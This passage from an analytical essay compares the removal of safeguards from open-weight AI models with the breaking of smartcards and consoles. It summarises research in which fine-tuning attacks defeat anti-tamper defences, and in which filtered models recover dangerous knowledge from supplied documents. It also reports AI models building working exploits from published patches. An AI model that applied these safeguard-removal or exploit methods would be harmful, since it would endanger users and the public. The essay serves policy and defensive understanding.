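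Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful material. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version the researchers tried scored at least 0.82. A developer who published only the first result would give buyers a very misleading idea of the defence's strength.

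The February summary of *TamperBench* named a method called Triplet as a leading defence. The current version drops that claim and says that defences of this kind "largely fail". *TamperBench*'s findings are limited because most of the models were small by current standards, and the tests covered only defences that teach a model to refuse, not those that keep it from learning something dangerous.

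Kuo and colleagues found, as did *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, that defences built to resist retraining can also fail against cheaper methods that involve no retraining. Kuo and colleagues attribute this to harmful knowledge from the model's initial training, which the defences suppress but do not remove.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

A developer can avoid that problem by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An automatic filter discards documents on the forbidden subjects before training begins. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by Kyle O'Brien and others in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge. O'Brien is also the survey's second author, and *TamperBench* did not test this approach, so it still needs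 independent attacks like those that proved so damaging to TAR.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The bigger drawback is that O'Brien's filter discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. A developer may also not learn that a filter was badly designed until a long training run ends, and may then have to start again.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. The survey reports that it has had less success with narrow scientific topics and does not make a model durably polite or inclined to refuse. OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say exactly why. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter, because defending a computer takes much the same knowledge as attacking it, and a model that knew nothing about software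 flaws would be of little help in fixing them.

A filtered model can also learn from what the user shows it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could answer questions about biological threats effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answers. Many current models can search the web, so the user may not have to find these sources himself.

### Does delay keep anyone out?

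Sceptics conclude that safeguards in an open-weight model only delay skilled people. Transformer calls it "more or less impossible" to prevent misuse of such models with current techniques. Casper and colleagues agree that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently difficult.

The argument for filtering dangerous material out of the training data is that an attacker must then supply the missing knowledge himself. He has to obtain the material, recognise which parts matter, and either train the model on them or include them with each question. An attacker who only has to remove a refusal can skip these steps, because the model already contains the knowledge. Anyone able to carry them out needs the model's help less than a beginner does. Filtering would therefore be most effective against the least capable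 attackers, who are also the most numerous and stand to gain the most from a knowledgeable assistant.

The disagreement depends partly on whether a filtered model could use a search engine to find the dangerous information left out of its training. Experts are better than beginners at finding specialised information online, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of AI models, so a filtered model might still be little help with biological weapons even if it can search. They know of no direct test of this in large models, and they say it is unclear whether obtaining the training data is a serious obstacle for an attacker.

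The sceptics have the better case on refusals, since thousands of altered models are already available to people with no skill. The other side's argument is stronger on knowledge, but only while the people who could restore that knowledge to a model don't share their work. One biologist who retrained a filtered model and published it would give every beginner what the filter had kept from them. That is less likely than someone publishing a model that has stopped refusing, because far fewer people have both the material and a wish to spread it, but the risk may still be too high when the harm could kill thousands of people.

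There is also little evidence so far of open-weight models causing disaster. Transformer thought that V3.2, an earlier DeepSeek model, probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and knew of few concrete cases of serious harm from the company's models apart from some reported cyberattacks. This is somewhat reassuring about the models already released, but much less so about more capable ones.

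### What developers decided in 2026

Developers have mostly dealt with the weakness of these safeguards by assessing how dangerous a model would be without them, which was uncommon until recently. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most widely downloaded language models of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported deliberately fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss, before release to see how harmful it could become. The other developers may have done more than they published.

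Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, ran a similar test before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in 2026. It also gave four outside organisations early access to look for dangerous abilities. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it released the weights because it judged Inkling unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not claim that the safeguards would stay on. It describes selecting training data to keep out dangerous abilities as an open research question.

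DeepSeek adopted a more formal version of this test on 3 December 2026. Approval to run a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights, and the company tests models intended for download without the filters it uses on its own service. In each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, it then compares the new model with others:

| Level | Ability in that area of risk | Publishing the weights |
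|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading served models | Needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading served models | Needs committee approval and a documented safety margin |

Comparing a model with those already available is sensible, because withholding it does little good if an attacker can download something equally dangerous. But if one developer publishes a much more dangerous model, other models become less dangerous by comparison, so a model that would have been L2 in the spring may be L1 by the autumn. DeepSeek also judges its own models, and 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep to such rules when they conflict with commercial interests.

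Developers also disagree about particular releases. In a report published in September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released the month before, created a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to models it hosts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good" (Amodei (2026), *Our position on open-weights models*). Supporters of open weights answer that closed models could leave a few companies with too much power. That is a serious reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove.

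A developer can also serve a model for a while before publishing its weights, and look for problems while it can still withdraw access. Thinking Machines Lab recommends widening access in stages like this. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. That left 11 days to find any reason not to publish them.

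## How quickly does the cost of an attack fall?

Dutch thieves took about ten years to get past immobilisers, and more than twelve years passed before anyone publicly broke the Xbox One's deepest protection. In both cases, attackers learned more and found better tools while the cars and consoles stayed the same. A maker who relies on the cost of an attack therefore needs to know how fast that cost will fall, and whether anything can raise it again after the sale.

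### Three judgements on the smartcard

*Tamper Resistance* sets out Ross Anderson's assessments of smartcards from the three editions of his textbook. In 2001, he knew of no technology that could keep a skilled, determined attacker out of a smartcard. In the 2007 second edition, he called this "still almost true", but thought that a break could take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019, when he was writing the third edition, he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to a few thousand.

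The cost of an attack rose before it fell, because pay-TV companies and banks paid for better cards in the 2000s. But only people who received new cards benefited. A card from 2001 was no stronger in 2007, and attackers knew more about it. Better designs can raise the cost of breaking the latest product, but products already sold usually only get cheaper to break, unless their maker can update them.

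Anderson's figures are one expert's estimates, but they give a rough idea of how quickly the cost falls. If a break cost $1 million in 2007 and $30,000 in 2019, the cost halved about every two and a half years. At that rate, a lock that cost $1 million to break when new would still cost about $435,000 after three years, but only about $250 after 30. The real cost won't fall so smoothly, since one published discovery can suddenly remove most of it.

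### Why chips get cheaper to break

Some of the fall came from laboratories that copy chips for a fee. When Anderson was writing the third edition, Chinese laboratories charged 30 cents per gate, one of the tiny circuits that make up a chip. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so an attacker could get a working simulation of the whole chip for $30,000 without understanding its design. He could then look for weaknesses in the simulation before attacking a real card. Once he understood one card well enough, cloning each further card would cost only as much as reading its memory.

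Reading the memory had also become easier. Each cell stores its bit as a few hundred electrons, which are hard to detect without disturbing them. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods found a way to automate the reading with a modern electron microscope, and could read a typical card's memory with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. Steve Weingart, who designed IBM's 4758, had predicted this in 2000.

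Attackers didn't have to pay to develop most of these tools. Chip makers need microscopes and fine probes to test their products, and they sell old probing stations second-hand. By 2019 the equipment industry was preparing for chips with features of nine nanometres, while most security chips still had features of about 100 nanometres. Reverse-engineering laboratories also have plenty of lawful customers, such as companies that suspect a rival of copying a patented circuit. Pay-TV pirates had started hiring these laboratories by the late 1990s.

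People who learn to attack one product can move on to another. In early 1995, soon after students had begun attacking pay-TV cards, a fraudster cloned the smartcards that gave Portuguese farmers a rebate on fuel. Petrol stations helped him by recording other customers' fuel on the false cards, and the fraud reportedly brought in about $30 million. Many ordinary products now have some tamper resistance, so students can practise on moderately difficult targets. Anderson's colleagues at Cambridge have taught a course in tamper resistance.

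A new method can also improve very quickly. Two researchers needed an expensive light detector to read an outdated chip. A year later, Skorobogatov read Actel's chip with an amateur astronomer's detector.

Some locks hold long enough to be useful. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, used a coded exchange to reject accessories from other makers, who needed several years and millions of dollars to get past it.

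### What AI had changed by late 2026

According to *Tamper Resistance*, skilled people had become the scarce resource in copying chips, because equipment could be rented and software bought. AI has since made some kinds of expert work much cheaper.

One example is HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, with about $100,000 of usage. The researcher was not an expert in the branch of mathematics behind HAWK.

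For the smallest version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. At an assumed billion steps a second, a computer would have needed 585 years before and would now need less than five minutes. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to regain their intended strength. No one was relying on HAWK yet. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, which employs some of HAWK's designers, calls it experimental.

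The HAWK result shows only that expert labour is getting cheaper. It does not concern tampering, because nobody altered or misused a device. A similar discovery would matter a great deal for tampering if it broke a signature scheme that phones or cars already use to check their software, because an attacker could then sign his own software.

AI's ability to turn software updates into attacks is more directly relevant. When a software maker fixes a flaw, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack devices that haven't been updated. This used to be slow work for specialists. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

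In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 flaws that Microsoft had recently repaired in the core of Windows. It built eight working attacks, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. They cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. The attacks are relevant to tamper resistance because they defeat the access control that stops a user from altering the system.

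The model worked from Microsoft's finished programs and from partial reconstructions made with standard tools, without the source code (the human-readable version of a program). Keeping a design secret therefore gives less protection than it used to, although it still earns a smartcard points in European ratings.

These were Anthropic's tests of its own model, and an attacker would still have to find targets and avoid detection. Anthropic can also refuse to serve a customer who asks for such attacks. But the research group Epoch AI got a similar result with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can run privately. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

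*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested slightly older models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that the lag has grown since. Both measured hacking skill in general. For someone defending a product, the results suggest that an AI company may be able to control who uses a new hacking ability for only about half a year.

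None of these tests involved opening a chip. An attacker who wants to read a smartcard's memory still has to prepare the sample and rent the microscope. AI may make it cheaper to analyse the microscope images, but these tests didn't measure by how much.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In February 2026 an earlier Claude model found 22 in Firefox, more than all sources combined reported in any month of 2025. Anthropic says Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated 14 of them high-severity. Mythos Preview then found many more, and Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says Firefox 150 fixed 271 of them.

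Mozilla admits that software makers long thought it unrealistic to eliminate every serious flaw, and instead tried to make attacks so expensive that only organisations with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now hopes to eliminate the flaws themselves. A defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one and can spend months looking for it. But a program contains a limited number of flaws, so if finding each one becomes cheap, the defender can eventually remove them all.

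This argument is fairly strong for a browser that updates itself on hundreds of millions of computers. But it depends on programmers not adding flaws faster than they remove them, and Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

Repairs also have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), but anyone can read the changed code. Half of the Firefox repairs that Xiao and colleagues studied had been public for at least 19 days before the release that contained them. Mythos Preview took just under an hour to build its first working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages.

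Finding flaws faster also makes more work for everyone who has to install the repairs. In October 2026, so many critical flaws became public that some people called it "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. Faster discovery therefore helps protect products that can update quickly but puts slower ones at greater risk.

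### How to renew protection

Updates can repair software, but a stolen key has to be replaced. If switching to spare keys didn't stop the pirates, satellite operators could replace the card, which was much cheaper than replacing the receiver. Designers of other expensive products can likewise put the secrets in a small part that the owner can swap.

How often an operator needs to renew its protection depends on how quickly an attacker can recover his costs. Suppose a pirate earns $10,000 a month from forged cards. If a break costs $1 million, he needs more than eight years to recover the money, so an operator that replaces its cards every five years will ruin him. If the break costs $30,000, he needs only three months. Sending five million subscribers a new $2 card every three months would cost the operator $40 million a year, so a cheaper attack can make the defence much more expensive.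 (The pirate's income and the number of subscribers are invented.)

Revocation, or cancelling a key so that the rest of the system refuses it, is easier when only a few devices are affected. It works best if every device has its own key, because cancelling a shared key also cuts off honest customers. It also requires someone to check the list of cancelled keys. Satellite receivers had no way to report back, so their cards had to withstand attack without help. *Tamper Resistance* argues that a device needs much less protection if it, or the device it communicates with, goes online at least occasionally.

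Replacing stolen keys does not help if the attacker can steal the new ones too. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the British agency GCHQ had broken into the systems that the card maker Gemalto used to load keys into phone SIMs, and had copied the keys for millions of cards. A customer who replaced one of these cards with another from Gemalto might have been no safer.

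Updates can also expose a device to attack. A cheap chip may have room for only one copy of its design, so it has to read an update once to check it and again to install it. An attacker who supplies a corrupted copy the second time could stop the device from working.

Detection and legal action can improve even when the device can't. A bank can learn to recognise forged cards sooner, and a court can close a pirate's business. Pay-TV operators sued Canadian reverse-engineering laboratories at least twice. But legal action works less well across borders, and outsiders find it harder to use the courts in China, where some of these laboratories now operate.

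### When nobody can renew it

Nobody can update the permanent start-up program in a phone or console, or recall an AI model's weights once people have downloaded them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks may be enough to fix some problems, but any that remain when the weights are published are permanent. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes AISI as calling this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

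Encrypted messages that an adversary has already recorded have the same problem. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA as saying that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. British officials said there was "no immediate threat", but the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A new cipher will protect only new messages, because adversaries will still have the copies they collected under the old one.

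Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that an organisation's readiness now depends more on how easily it can change its algorithms than on its confidence in any one of them. A device can't make that change if its permanent start-up program accepts only one kind of signature. If someone breaks that kind of signature in 2040, the device will accept forged software for as long as it is in use.

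This is a serious problem for cars, medical devices and industrial controls, which people may use for decades. Xiao and colleagues single out medical devices and industrial controls as particularly exposed, because their owners often have to wait for a scheduled shutdown or for the maker before installing a repair. Makers of these products should keep the permanent code as small as possible, give every unit its own key, and put the keys and algorithms where an engineer can replace them. Someone also has to pay for updates long after the last sale, even if the maker has gone out of business.

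If none of this is possible, the buyer should judge the lock by the likely cost of an attack in the product's last year of use, when the product may still be as dangerous as it was when new. The maker could also set a date for retiring the product, but this works only if someone can find every unit and the owners are required to give them up.
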